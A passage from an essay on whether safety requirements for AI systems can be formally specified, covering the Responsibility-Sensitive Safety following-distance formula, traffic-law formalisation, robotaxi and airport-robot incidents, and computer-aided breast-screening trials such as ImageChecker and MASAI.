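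The formula is more useful when g is much better than f, for instance when g is a large model too slow to run in a car. Even then, an engineer has to compare g's outputs with labels to know whether g matches what people mean by "pedestrian". When the annotators change their minds about scooters and the engineer retrains g, the text of the specification stays the same, but its meaning changes and the old proof no longer applies.

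## Traffic rules and the practice of driving

The distance between two cars is one of the easiest things in traffic to specify formally. The emergency brake's property is that a moving car is always more than Δ away from the objects around it, which depends only on positions and speeds once another part of the car has found the objects. But no single Δ suits every speed, because five metres is ample in a car park and far too little on a motorway.

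In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) derive a distance that depends on both cars' speeds. The distance is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model they developed at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

### A safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another along a single lane, the rear car at speed v and the front car at speed w. The front car suddenly brakes, at a rate of at most B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time, at a rate of a. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b. The cars will not collide if the gap between them is greater than

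d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and b = 4 m/s²:

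d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

With b = 6 m/s² the third term falls to 38.5, and the distance is only about 24 metres. The formula is exact in both cases, but b is the least braking that people are entitled to expect from the rear car in an emergency, not a measure of what its brakes can do. Choosing b therefore means deciding how sharply a car should have to brake.

Choosing B involves a similar judgement. If B is too low, the proof does not cover a car ahead that brakes harder than expected. If B is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example with b = 4, that means keeping 68 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

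The proof is short. The situation becomes dangerous when the gap stops being safe. For the next ρ seconds, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off until the situation is no longer dangerous. A collision can happen only after the situation becomes dangerous, and at that moment the gap is still just large enough for this response. The rear car therefore reaches a safe distance or stops without hitting the front car. The same reasoning applies each time the gap closes, so the rear car never hits the front car, provided that the front car never brakes harder than B and never rolls backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal models and safety theorems for this case and for two cars driving towards each other in one lane.

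Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as one interpretation of the legal duty of care, which obliges people to take reasonable care in activities that could harm others. They acknowledge that the norms behind this duty are "fluid" and that courts clarify them over time, so they want regulators to set the parameters. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption a safety model has to make about other road users but doesn't set their values. UN Regulation 157 sets a distance for lane-keeping systems, which was 22.5 metres in the earlier example of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. The RSS formula gives the same distance at that speed if b is about 4.7 and the other values stay the same, so the regulation's drafters in effect chose a braking rate when they chose a time gap.

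This is a difficult case for the ethnomethodological critique, whose first premise is that people decide in each situation what counts as meeting a requirement. A committee can set b years in advance, and two drivers on a motorway need not renegotiate it. A wet road calls for a different b, and somebody has to decide when a road is wet, but tyre grip is a physical quantity that engineers can measure, at least roughly.

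RSS gives less guidance on when a car should go. It formalises five "common sense" rules, one of which is that "right-of-way is given, not taken", so a car with priority still has to avoid a driver who ignores that priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want the model to be useful, meaning that it should not make cars so defensive that they block traffic. Their example is a car that changes lanes only when no other driver would have to adjust. On a busy road it might never change lanes, because drivers rely on one another to make room. The car can use the safe distance to determine when it must not move into a gap, but not whether the driver behind is opening the gap for it.

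### Traffic law in logic

Several groups have tried to formalise the written rules of the road. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) describes how Rizaldi expressed the German rules on overtaking in temporal logic and verified the result with Isabelle, a program for checking proofs. Matthias Althoff's group in Munich has since written German motorway rules in a temporal logic with time limits. For example, if another car cuts in, the driver behind has a fixed number of seconds to restore the safe distance.

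Such numbers are the usual way of dealing with open terms, meaning words whose application takes judgement. Suppose that a driver who has overtaken must return to the right-hand lane "without undue delay". A monitor can check this once it becomes

G [overtaken ⇒ F₍₀,T₎ in right-hand lane]

where T is the longest permitted delay in seconds. Engineers could base T on court decisions or on how long careful drivers take. If T is 5, a driver who stays out for eight seconds to pass a second lorry breaks the formula, although few police officers would object. An exception for a second lorry would solve this, but someone then has to decide how far ahead that lorry may be. The result may still be good enough for a motorway, where the situations are fairly uniform and a needless return to the right-hand lane does little harm.

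Collenette and colleagues do the opposite and leave the open terms as they are. They went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and turned those that apply to self-driving cars into 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. (One they left out forbids tinted glasses in poor visibility.) The car sends the program a context, which is either "standard" or "emergency", along with a set of beliefs about the road and a set of intentions. A rule r applies in a situation s when

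beliefs(r) ⊆ beliefs(s), intentions(r) ⊆ intentions(s) and context(r) = context(s)

The program then returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" if it has legal backing or "should" if the Code only recommends it, and the car makes the final decision.

Rule 226 of the Code requires headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", which it explains as "generally when you cannot see for more than 100 metres". The Prolog version reduces this condition to a single symbol, visibilitySeriouslyReduced, and omits both the 100 metres and "generally". Some other part of the car has to decide whether the symbol is true, much as the Stewards at Henley decided which boat to enter as the winner. There is also a small mistranslation, because the Code allows drivers to use fog lights in such conditions (they "may"), but the program has only two labels and returns "should". A third label would fix this,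 so it is not evidence for the critique. The omission of "generally" is better evidence, because that word allows for cases the drafters had not thought of.

Following the rules to the letter can also confuse people. Collenette and colleagues point out that Rule 113 permits driving at night without headlights on some lit streets, which would worry other road users. They therefore let the car do more than the rules require, but the rules do not specify when it should.

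### Exceptions and open terms

Lawyers are used to rules that do not cover everything. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken examined the Dutch rules of the road to see how hard they would be for a computer to follow. Prakken considers them easier than most law, because traffic is relatively simple and predictable and people need precise rules to coordinate quickly.

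Many of the exceptions are explicit. Traffic from the right has priority at junctions, but a driver on an unpaved road gives way to one on a paved road, and everyone gives way to trams. Traffic lights override priority signs, signs override general rules, and a police officer's instructions override them all. For years lawmakers had not said whether a driver pulling out of an entrance had to give way to someone who would otherwise have had to wait. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that the duty to give way during such special manoeuvres overrides the other priority rules. Logics in which a higher-ranked rule can defeat a lower one can represent all of this, so exceptions alone do not make a rule impossible to formalise. Prakken regards the problem of reasoning with conflicting rules as essentially solved.

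The difficulty lies in clauses such as Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to cause danger on the road or impede traffic. According to Prakken, it covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids, and it creates an implicit exception to every specific rule whose observance would cause danger or obstruction. Article 5 closely resembles Garfinkel's "et cetera", except that the legislature wrote it down. People still need judgement to recognise danger and obstruction when they meet them.

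Prakken's example comes from California, which has a similar rule against impeding traffic. For safety reasons, Google had capped its self-driving cars at 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit. The police stopped one that was driving at 24 mph with a long queue behind it. A program could easily have confirmed that the car was obeying its 25 mph cap. Whether it was impeding the "normal and reasonable movement of traffic" depended on who was behind it and how long they had been there.

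An engineer could add a rule to pull over when more than five cars are waiting. This would have been an improvement, and the California case gives no reason to think it would fail often. But drivers also break rules in ways that others accept. Prakken mentions keeping up with traffic that is slightly over the speed limit, and crossing a forbidden line to pass a stationary vehicle when there is no oncoming traffic. Prakken therefore thinks a self-driving car's behaviour should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", with the law as one consideration among several. Designers would still have to specify formally what the law requires, because the correct conclusion depends on how the rules rank against each other.

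Dutch liability law adds duties that the traffic rules do not contain. When a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, courts almost always hold the car's owner liable, even if the other person made a mistake, so a prudent driver has to expect mistakes. In one case a court remarked that cycling in the dark without a light is not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam. The right speed for a car at night therefore depends partly on local habits. In a shorter paper, *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law* (2017), Prakken argues that designers should work on this kind of anticipation before moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

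### Ranking the rules

A rulebook is a formal way of telling a car what to do when it cannot obey every rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed the idea for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. A rule is a function r that gives each possible course of events x a violation score r(x), which is zero if x complies fully. A speed limit, for instance, can count the seconds that the car spends above 45 km/h. The rules have an order of priority, which may be incomplete. Of two courses of events, x is at least as good as y if

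for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

In one example, an obstacle lies in the car's path. The car can remain blocked (path a), pass within the lane but closer than a set clearance (path b), or keep the clearance by crossing the lane boundary (path c). Avoiding a blockage ranks highest, so b and c are both better than a. Path b is best if staying in the lane ranks above clearance, and c is best if the order is reversed. If nobody has ranked these two rules, b and c are incomparable under the rulebook, and the engineers may choose either.

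Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulation set the priorities among rules, after public debate. They suggest that a car could use data to learn details such as how much clearance to leave, and so adapt to local driving culture, while the safety rules keep the highest priority.

Rulebooks partly answer the critique, because they allow for good drivers who sometimes break rules and for what Prakken calls rule-guided behaviour. But a strict ranking is cruder than the way people weigh competing concerns. If clearance ranks above staying in the lane and is scored by how many centimetres are missing, the car will cross the line to gain a single centimetre. Engineers can avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank and using a weighted sum of their scores, but they then have to choose the weights.

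Adding rules later is also awkward. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom of the ranking preserves every existing strict preference, but a rule added higher up can overturn them. An exception discovered after an accident will often belong near the top, and engineers must then recheck which of their earlier decisions still hold. The et cetera problem therefore makes more work for engineers using this formalism, even if someone can write down each new exception.

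### Yielding as joint action

Ranking the rules does not help when a car cannot determine which one applies. At a four-way stop, the driver who arrives first goes first, but drivers who arrive almost together have to work out who goes first. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, calls this a subtle cooperative dance in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026). Drivers notice when another car creeps forward or slows slightly, and they respond at once. The self-driving cars that Brown filmed in the United States stopped and waited a very long time before moving. Sometimes another car moved at the same time, and they stopped again.

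*The Halting Problem*, a 2023 study by Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, includes the video described at the beginning, in which a family waved a car on. The study used 70 YouTube videos, mostly made by enthusiasts trying out the cars. According to the University of Copenhagen, the family had to jump back onto the pavement when the car set off, and the person in the back seat rolled down the window to apologise.

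Better gesture recognition would have helped the car respond to the wave, but the sequence also shows that permission to go can lapse without anyone signalling its withdrawal. The wave gave the car permission, but when the car stayed where it was, the family reasonably took this as an offer to let them cross. The permission lapsed because of how the car had responded. By the time the family stepped out, they and the car had together produced a new meaning for the wave, which is what Goguen meant by calling social events emergent.

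Engineers can formalise part of this. A possible rule for a car that has stopped for a person p is

G [stopped for p ⇒ (¬move W (p has crossed ∨ p has released the car))]

where W means that the car stays still until one of the two conditions holds, or for ever if neither does. It is a safety property in the strict sense. To cover the family, the engineer has to add that a release expires, say after three seconds. With that addition the formula would have kept the car still while they crossed. It is a conservative condition, meaning that it prevents the dangerous behaviour at the price of ruling out some that would have been safe. If someone waves once and then waits patiently for ten seconds, the car stays put.

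Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown, disputes in the Stockholm University article that standing still is harmless. She says people in traffic have no "time-out mode" and react to a car that stops just as they react to one that moves. She thinks the car should promptly use any room they make for it. Brown adds in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that the filmed cars' most common response to anything unusual was to stop, even for a traffic cone slightly out of place. Brown and two colleagues have proposed that designers treat gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping as elements a car can use to make an offer, accept one or show urgency.

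Many formal safety arguments depend on a state to which the system can always retreat. In RSS that state is a standstill, which works for rear-end collisions because the car behind is responsible for keeping its distance. At a crossing, however, a stationary car can itself cause difficulty. A specification can require the car to stop, but whether the stop lets someone cross or leaves them unsure what the car will do depends on how they interpret it.

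### Robots in an airport

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) found similar trouble among pedestrians. They filmed two kinds of cleaning robot for six hours at a large European airport and analysed 22 short clips in detail. In one clip, a robot stopped in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. They waited a few seconds and then walked round it. The robot then started again and headed into the new path of the mother and child, and the mother had to pull the child along to get past in time.

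Another robot steered for a small gap in a café queue. The people stepped apart to let it through, but it stopped and wiggled. They widened the gap, and it eventually turned and went round them. A planner that represents the scene as obstacles and free space will classify that gap as drivable, although to the people it was the space between the first and second in line. Outside the toilets, a robot came between travellers and their luggage. Judged by distance alone, these were several separate obstacles, but the luggage belonged with its owners.

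Brown and colleagues describe these as failures of accountability in the ethnomethodological sense, because nobody could tell what the robots were doing. A specification could address some of these failures. An engineer could forbid a robot to pass between two people in a queue, and researchers already have programs that detect queues from where people stand and which way they face. It is harder to specify what a robot should do when people start using the same space differently. One robot was cleaning an empty gate without difficulty when a plane arrived, and within moments it was in the passengers' way. A rule linked to the flight schedule might have moved the robot in time, but it would not have helped with a crowd that had gathered for some other reason.

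The robots mostly avoided collisions, the delays were brief, and the airport considered them a success. Brown and colleagues reply that the cleaners had to watch over the robots and sometimes take control, and that the robots also relied on passengers stepping aside. Public places can absorb a good deal of disruption, so a few clumsy robots can manage because the people around them are competent. It is reasonable to worry that this would not hold for hundreds of robots, but six hours with a few is not enough to tell.

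None of these video studies can show how often things go wrong, because enthusiasts chose what to upload and the researchers chose clips that brought out the problems. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) credit such work with realism and nuance but point out that single instances do not allow systematic evaluation. Brown and colleagues would probably agree, since they say they were not evaluating the robots.

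### Robotaxi incidents and crash rates

Robotaxis have driven enough to provide other kinds of evidence. Early reports were mostly about the cars blocking traffic. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reproduced a post about six cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, that stood at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes while traffic stopped.

A more serious case followed in October 2023, when another car hit a pedestrian, who ended up in contact with a Cruise car. According to Brown, the Cruise car detected a collision and stopped, then tried to pull over to avoid further danger and dragged the person about six metres. Pulling over after a collision is a sensible rule, but it needs the exception "unless somebody may be under the car". A human driver would have known that a person who disappears from view is still there. The case supports the premise that nobody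 can list the situations in advance, and it shows that an unlisted one can do much more harm than an 11-second delay. It does not support the premise that people settle what counts as a success in the situation, since nobody would have disputed that this was a failure.

Two episodes from late 2025 involved Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In Austin, Texas, the school district recorded about twenty occasions on which Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus, some of them after the company had changed its software. Waymo issued a recall in December. A school bus shows that drivers must stop by flashing red lights and extending a stop sign, so the rule is one of the easiest in traffic law to formalise:

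G [bus ahead is stopped with red lights flashing ⇒ ¬pass the bus]

These robotaxi failures do not support the ethnomethodological critique, because the remedy is more specification and better testing of bus detection.

The other episode came on 20 December, when a power cut put out traffic signals in much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and worsened the congestion, and the company suspended its service. The law requires drivers to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo had programmed its cars to do this. The company said that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and with so many signals out at once, the requests caused delays. Having staff supply the judgement that the program lacked was sensible, and it works when unusual cases arrive one at a time, but a power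 cut produces thousands of them together.

Such incidents have to be weighed against the crash record. In 2025 Waymo's researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but a slightly favourable choice of comparison would be unlikely to produce differences this large.

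These figures are the best reply to the critique on collisions. Human drivers understand a wave or a glance much better than a robotaxi does, yet they injure pedestrians far more often because they speed, drink and look at their phones. Preventing injuries seems to depend mostly on attention, distance and prompt braking, which formal conditions describe well.

The crash figures, though, exclude near misses in which the family jumps clear, and delays to a fire engine behind a stationary car, even if somebody dies because of the delay. They are also weak evidence about deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car would need to drive about 30 million miles to support the claim that it matches human drivers on fatal accidents, and 30 billion to support the claim that it is a thousand times safer. Strictly, the mileage count restarts whenever the planning software changes. Even a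 system that causes an accident once in N hours on average has roughly a one in three chance of getting through N hours without any.

### What learned drivers have gained

A network trained on recordings of human driving can learn how people edge into a junction or take a gap, much as a detector learns what annotators mean by "pedestrian". By late 2025 Waymo had made its cars noticeably more assertive, partly because their excessive caution held up other traffic. A car that crosses thousands of unlit traffic signals in a day handles four-way stops far better than most of the cars in the early videos.

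Researchers have built interaction-aware controllers, which use a model of human drivers to predict how others would respond to each manoeuvre the car might make, then pick the one that scores best on criteria such as safety and comfort. This represents driving as joint action to some extent, since the controller considers how its own movement affects other drivers. But Scarì and colleagues found that developers mostly test such controllers on simulated people, often generated by simple models that misrepresent how humans drive. The original study of one of the most influential controllers had eight human participants. Scarì and colleagues tested the same controller with people in a driving simulator, using a motorway merge, and measured how safe people felt, how they rated the other vehicle, how hard they had to work and whether the merge succeeded. They found important differences from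 merging with another human that measures of the car's own performance would have missed.

Specifying what such a controller should achieve is harder. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) adopts a definition that requires a car to behave predictably and comply with the social expectations of the people around it, including local norms and informal rules. The paper reports that research on how those norms and signals differ between cultures is still limited. The definition is a reasonable requirement, but a program could check it only against a record of what local people expected, and their expectations may change as they get used to robotaxis. Pedestrians who learn that the cars always stop may begin to step out in front of them, and the engineers would then have to decide whether the cars should still always stop.

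For now, engineers can combine learned driving practice with formal limits set by people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define RSS independently of how a car makes its decisions, so a learned driver can propose a manoeuvre and a short program can reject it if it breaks the safe distance. The limits still affect how the car drives. If it keeps 43 metres from the car in front on a busy motorway, other drivers will move into the gap, and it will have to drop back each time. With a gap of 24 metres this would happen less often, but the car would have to brake harder when something went wrong.

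## Safety that depends on how people work with the system: breast screening

The distance a self-driving car keeps depends partly on other drivers, who may move into the gap in front of it. A breast-screening detector has its effect only through the people who use it. It marks suspicious areas on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and a person then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

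Such a detector is fairly easy to specify. For women aged 50 to 70 who attend routine screening, a hospital might require

Pr(detector marks the cancer | cancer) ≥ 0.90
with Pr(detector marks nothing | no cancer) = 0.60

The first probability is the detector's sensitivity, and the second is its specificity. Engineers can raise one at the expense of the other by changing how suspicious an area has to look before the detector marks it, so the requirement has to cover both. Like Burton's criterion for pedestrians, the requirement allows a limited share of errors. The labels are more reliable than those for pedestrians, because a biopsy or a clear result at the next screening settles most cases.

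The hospital cares more about a different sensitivity. As Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, point out, a machine's sensitivity is the share of cancers it marks correctly, while a human reader's is the share of cancers that the reader recalls. An invented example shows how far the two can come apart. Of 1,000 women with cancer, the detector marks the cancer in 900. Let p be the chance that a reader recalls a woman whose cancer the detector marked, and q the chance for a woman whose cancer it did not mark. The number of missed cancers is

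900(1 − p) + 100(1 − q)

| How readers use the marks | p | q | Missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| They work without the detector | 0.85 | 0.35 | 200 |
| They look again wherever there is a mark | 0.90 | 0.35 | 155 |
| They look again, and take the absence of a mark as reassuring | 0.90 | 0.10 | 180 |
| They dismiss most marks, but still find their absence reassuring | 0.85 | 0.10 | 225 |

The detector meets its specification in every row where readers use it, but a hospital that bought it to reduce the 200 missed cancers could end up missing 155 or 225.

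### How readers made sense of prompts

In the 1990s researchers at Edinburgh studied screening much as the Lancaster team had studied air traffic control. In *Computer-Aided Mammography*, Hartswood and Procter (1999) report on watching and interviewing readers, the people who interpret mammograms, at six British screening centres. Two readers usually examined each case, but the centres combined their opinions differently. Four recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. One had dropped this rule because it produced more recalls than it could manage, and now asked a third reader to decide. Another had tried discussing disagreements but stopped because readers insisted on the kinds of feature they were good at spotting.

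Readers also left notes for each other, such as "BT" (breast tissue), which meant that the first reader had seen something and thought it harmless. Some used the first reader's decisions to check their own performance. One, when reading second, went through the batch in reverse order because they thought tired readers make more mistakes towards the end.

Hartswood and Procter were helping to develop PROMAM, a prototype that printed its marks, or prompts, on a sheet of paper. Its designers intended a prompt only as a cue to look at an area. Neither a prompt nor its absence had any diagnostic meaning. But three radiologists who thought aloud while using it kept trying to work out what each prompt meant. One accepted a prompt for specks of calcium where there plainly weren't any, because it drew attention to a place where readers sometimes miss cancers. Another could find no reason for a prompt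 and had to decide whether the system had detected something she couldn't see. Some of their explanations were wrong. They thought certain prompts marked differences between the left and right breasts, but the program did not check for such differences and had marked dense tissue.

In a small trial with five readers and 2,002 old cases, the researchers explained beforehand that prompts were only cues. After 11 of the 16 sessions with prompts, readers said the prompts had affected at least one decision to recall. Sometimes a prompt had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, as intended. But they also used prompts to settle doubts about things they had already seen. One reader called the absence of a prompt reassuring, perhaps "falsely reassuring sometimes".

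Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2003), in *'Repairing' the Machine*, extended this ethnomethodological work to a clinical trial of another detector, ImageChecker. ImageChecker's makers trained its algorithm on a collection of cases, whereas PROMAM relied partly on a simple hand-written rule for clusters of calcium. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, describe about a month of observation, partly in the trial and partly in everyday screening. Readers built up what the researchers call a "biography" of the tool, a set of beliefs about what it would and would not mark. One reader said she would probably recall a woman with dense breasts because of the tool's prompt, and would probably have let the case go without it.

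A speaker who notices that a listener looks puzzled can explain again, which the study of conversation calls "repair". ImageChecker could not do this, so readers had to explain its marks for themselves. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) returns to this fieldwork and quotes a reader who dismissed a row of marks as being on "innocent things". Another took a mark to be an artefact, a flaw in the image, of a kind the tool often marked near the edge of the film. A human first reader writes notes for a colleague who knows what is worth mentioning, but ImageChecker added work for the people it was supposed to help, because they had to sort the relevant marks from the rest.

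Hartswood and colleagues concluded that conventional clinical trials are a poor way to evaluate such tools, because they miss how the work depends on its setting and on collaboration. Readers in the ImageChecker trial decided alone, without the earlier mammograms, medical records and colleagues they would normally have consulted. A month of observation showed that readers were using the prompts in a way the trial's instructions ruled out. It could not show how many cancers this affected, but experiments could then measure the consequences.

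### Experiments with wrong prompts

In the trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with ImageChecker's prompts and once without. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to the readers' sensitivity or specificity. Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini, who studied software reliability at City University in London, reanalysed the data with several colleagues to look for differences that the average might hide.

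Without prompts, readers had missed cancers in 741 of 2,994 decisions, or 24.7 per cent. In 314 of the 741, ImageChecker had marked the cancer correctly. If readers had acted on all these marks and otherwise decided as before, they would have missed only 14.3 per cent. Instead, some decisions improved with the prompts and others got worse:

| Cancers on which a reader's two decisions differed | Better with prompts | Worse with prompts |
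|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker marked the cancer | 147 | 113 |
| ImageChecker did not mark the cancer | 73 | 89 |

The totals are 220 better and 202 worse, so the effects nearly cancelled out. ImageChecker also tended to miss the cancers readers found difficult, which limited its benefit. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that tuning a detector to the cases its users tend to miss might help more than raising its average sensitivity. The hospital's specification would not distinguish between two such detectors.

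The trial contained few cancers that ImageChecker had missed, so the researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases. It had 30 cancers, of which the tool had marked 11 only in the wrong place and left nine with no marks at all. Twenty readers from the original trial saw the cases with prompts, and their sensitivity was just 52 per cent. The researchers then showed the same cases without prompts to 19 other readers, who reached 68 per cent. Experienced readers examined the cancers again, and the researchers concluded that six were probably invisible on a mammogram. For the other 24, the results were as follows:

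| Visible cancers | Recalled with prompts | Recalled without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 61% | 73% |
| No mark at all | 33% | 54% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 55% | 67% |
| Marked correctly | 81% | 90% |

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the surprising results of the first. The last row of the table gives some reason for caution, because wrong prompts can hardly explain why the group with prompts also did worse on correctly marked cancers, although that difference was not statistically significant. The readers without prompts also recalled slightly more healthy women, so they may simply have been more inclined to recall women in general. Even so, the gap for unmarked cancers was 21 percentage points, more than twice the gap for correctly marked ones.

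The readers' experience gave them good reason to take a lack of marks as a sign of health. ImageChecker put about two marks on an average case, so an unmarked mammogram was unusual, and in each set of 60 cases in the original trial, only one or two cancers had no mark. The habit did harm when readers carried it over to a set with nine unmarked cancers. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, eight thought the new cases were as easy as the old ones or easier, and five found the prompts more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

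Instructions can partly change such habits. In later experiments, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that a mild warning about the tool's errors had no effect, but a stronger one reduced over-reliance on it. How a hospital introduces a detector to its staff therefore affects how many cancers they find with it.

### Trials of whole arrangements

Detectors have improved greatly since then, and the best evidence about them comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). The trial randomly assigned women in the national screening programme to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with Transpara, neural network software that scores each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read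 examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review from 2026, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. The group with AI had 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the other group 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both. In the later results that *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29 per cent, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. If this counts readings, about one examination in eight still had two readers, since

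1 − (1 + 0.12)/2 = 0.44

A higher detection rate does not necessarily help patients, because some small cancers would never have caused trouble. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The group with AI had 12 per cent fewer. The trial was designed to show that AI was not appreciably worse on this measure, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, which counts interval cancers as misses, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and this difference was statistically significant. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. This is strong evidence that the arrangement was at least as safe as the usual one, and fairly good evidence that it was better.

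*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a newer trial, ScreenTrustMRI, which offered places to women with a clear mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9 per cent. The trial's definition of failure resembles a formal specification. It counts a failure if, within 27 months, a woman has an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres or cancer in the lymph nodes. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among the women who had the MRI scan. Since every participant had a high score, the trial measured the benefit of scanning such women and did not compare the AI with other ways of choosing them.

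The National Health Service has just begun recruiting for EDITH, a trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial will run for three years, so it has no results yet.

None of these trials needed a formal description of how radiologists work. MASAI's organisers had to decide which software to use and how many people would read each examination, but not how much weight a radiologist should give to a low score. If low scores reassured some radiologists too much, the trial's results already include the cancers they missed. This partly answers the complaint that trials ignore the social side of the work. The ImageChecker trial took readers out of their usual surroundings, while MASAI tested the arrangement in a working screening programme.

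### Specifying the outcome without the work

A screening programme can therefore state its main safety requirement precisely without formalising what readers do. For example, it might require

interval cancers within two years ≤ 2 per 1,000 women screened
women recalled ≤ 30 per 1,000 women screened

Another advantage of counting interval cancers is that nobody has to decide what a reader ought to have seen, which can be difficult. A limit on "missed" cancers would require that judgement for every case. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 37 and none in the other 82.

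The ethnomethodological critique has little force against a requirement of this kind, because the requirement does not describe the work, but it does count against the assumption that an arrangement that meets the requirement in one clinic will meet it in another. The clinics in Hartswood and Procter's study handled disagreements in different ways, and one read only about half its cases twice. The same detector would therefore have changed the work differently in each clinic.

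Under MASAI's rule, the score determines who gets a second reader, so a software update can change the radiologists' work as well as the detector's accuracy. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions* found that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1 per cent for the version used in MASAI. This is probably an improvement. For interval cancers, the two versions gave the top score about equally often.

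According to Alberdi and colleagues, a trial's result could carry over to a new clinic if we could sort combinations of cases and readers into classes, knew how common each class is in that clinic, and found that the classes predict errors well enough. The calculation is then a weighted average, like the one for a car's failures by day and by night. A clinic can count its patients with dense breasts, but it is much harder to know in advance whether its readers will treat a dense breast with no marks as the trial's readers did, especially since they will keep learning about the tool after it arrives.

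Procter and colleagues expect better detectors to have the same trouble as ImageChecker. A detector's accuracy can vary between types of tumour and drift over time, and clinicians have to justify their decisions to others even when the tool is as good as they are. Procter and colleagues conclude that the tool must be able to account for its output. MASAI is some evidence that a tool can succeed without doing so, since detection rose with software that sums up an examination as a number from 1 to 10. The trial does not show whether radiologists would have done better with explanations.

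### Whether monitoring is enough

A hospital manager could reasonably reply that nobody needs to predict how readers in a new clinic will behave. The clinic can install the detector, count recalls and interval cancers, and change the arrangement if the figures get worse. Screening centres already work like this to some extent. The centre that switched to a third reader did so because of its recall rate, and staff meet regularly to review interval cancers.

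This is the best reply to the critique in this case, and it seems right for recalls. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and recalls 300. Chance alone would typically change the yearly number by about 17, so a rise to 375 a year would be obvious within months.

Missed cancers are much harder to monitor. At a rate of 2 per 1,000, the same clinic would expect 20 interval cancers from a year's screening, with a typical chance variation of about 4.5. If a bad habit raised the rate by a quarter, there would be 25, which could easily be bad luck. The excess reaches twice the chance variation after n years of screening when

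5n = 2√(20n), so n = 3.2

The clinic would then have to wait about two more years for the last of those cancers to appear, and by then it might well have a new version of the software. Pooling figures from a hundred clinics would reveal a general problem much sooner, but could hide one that affected only a few clinics.

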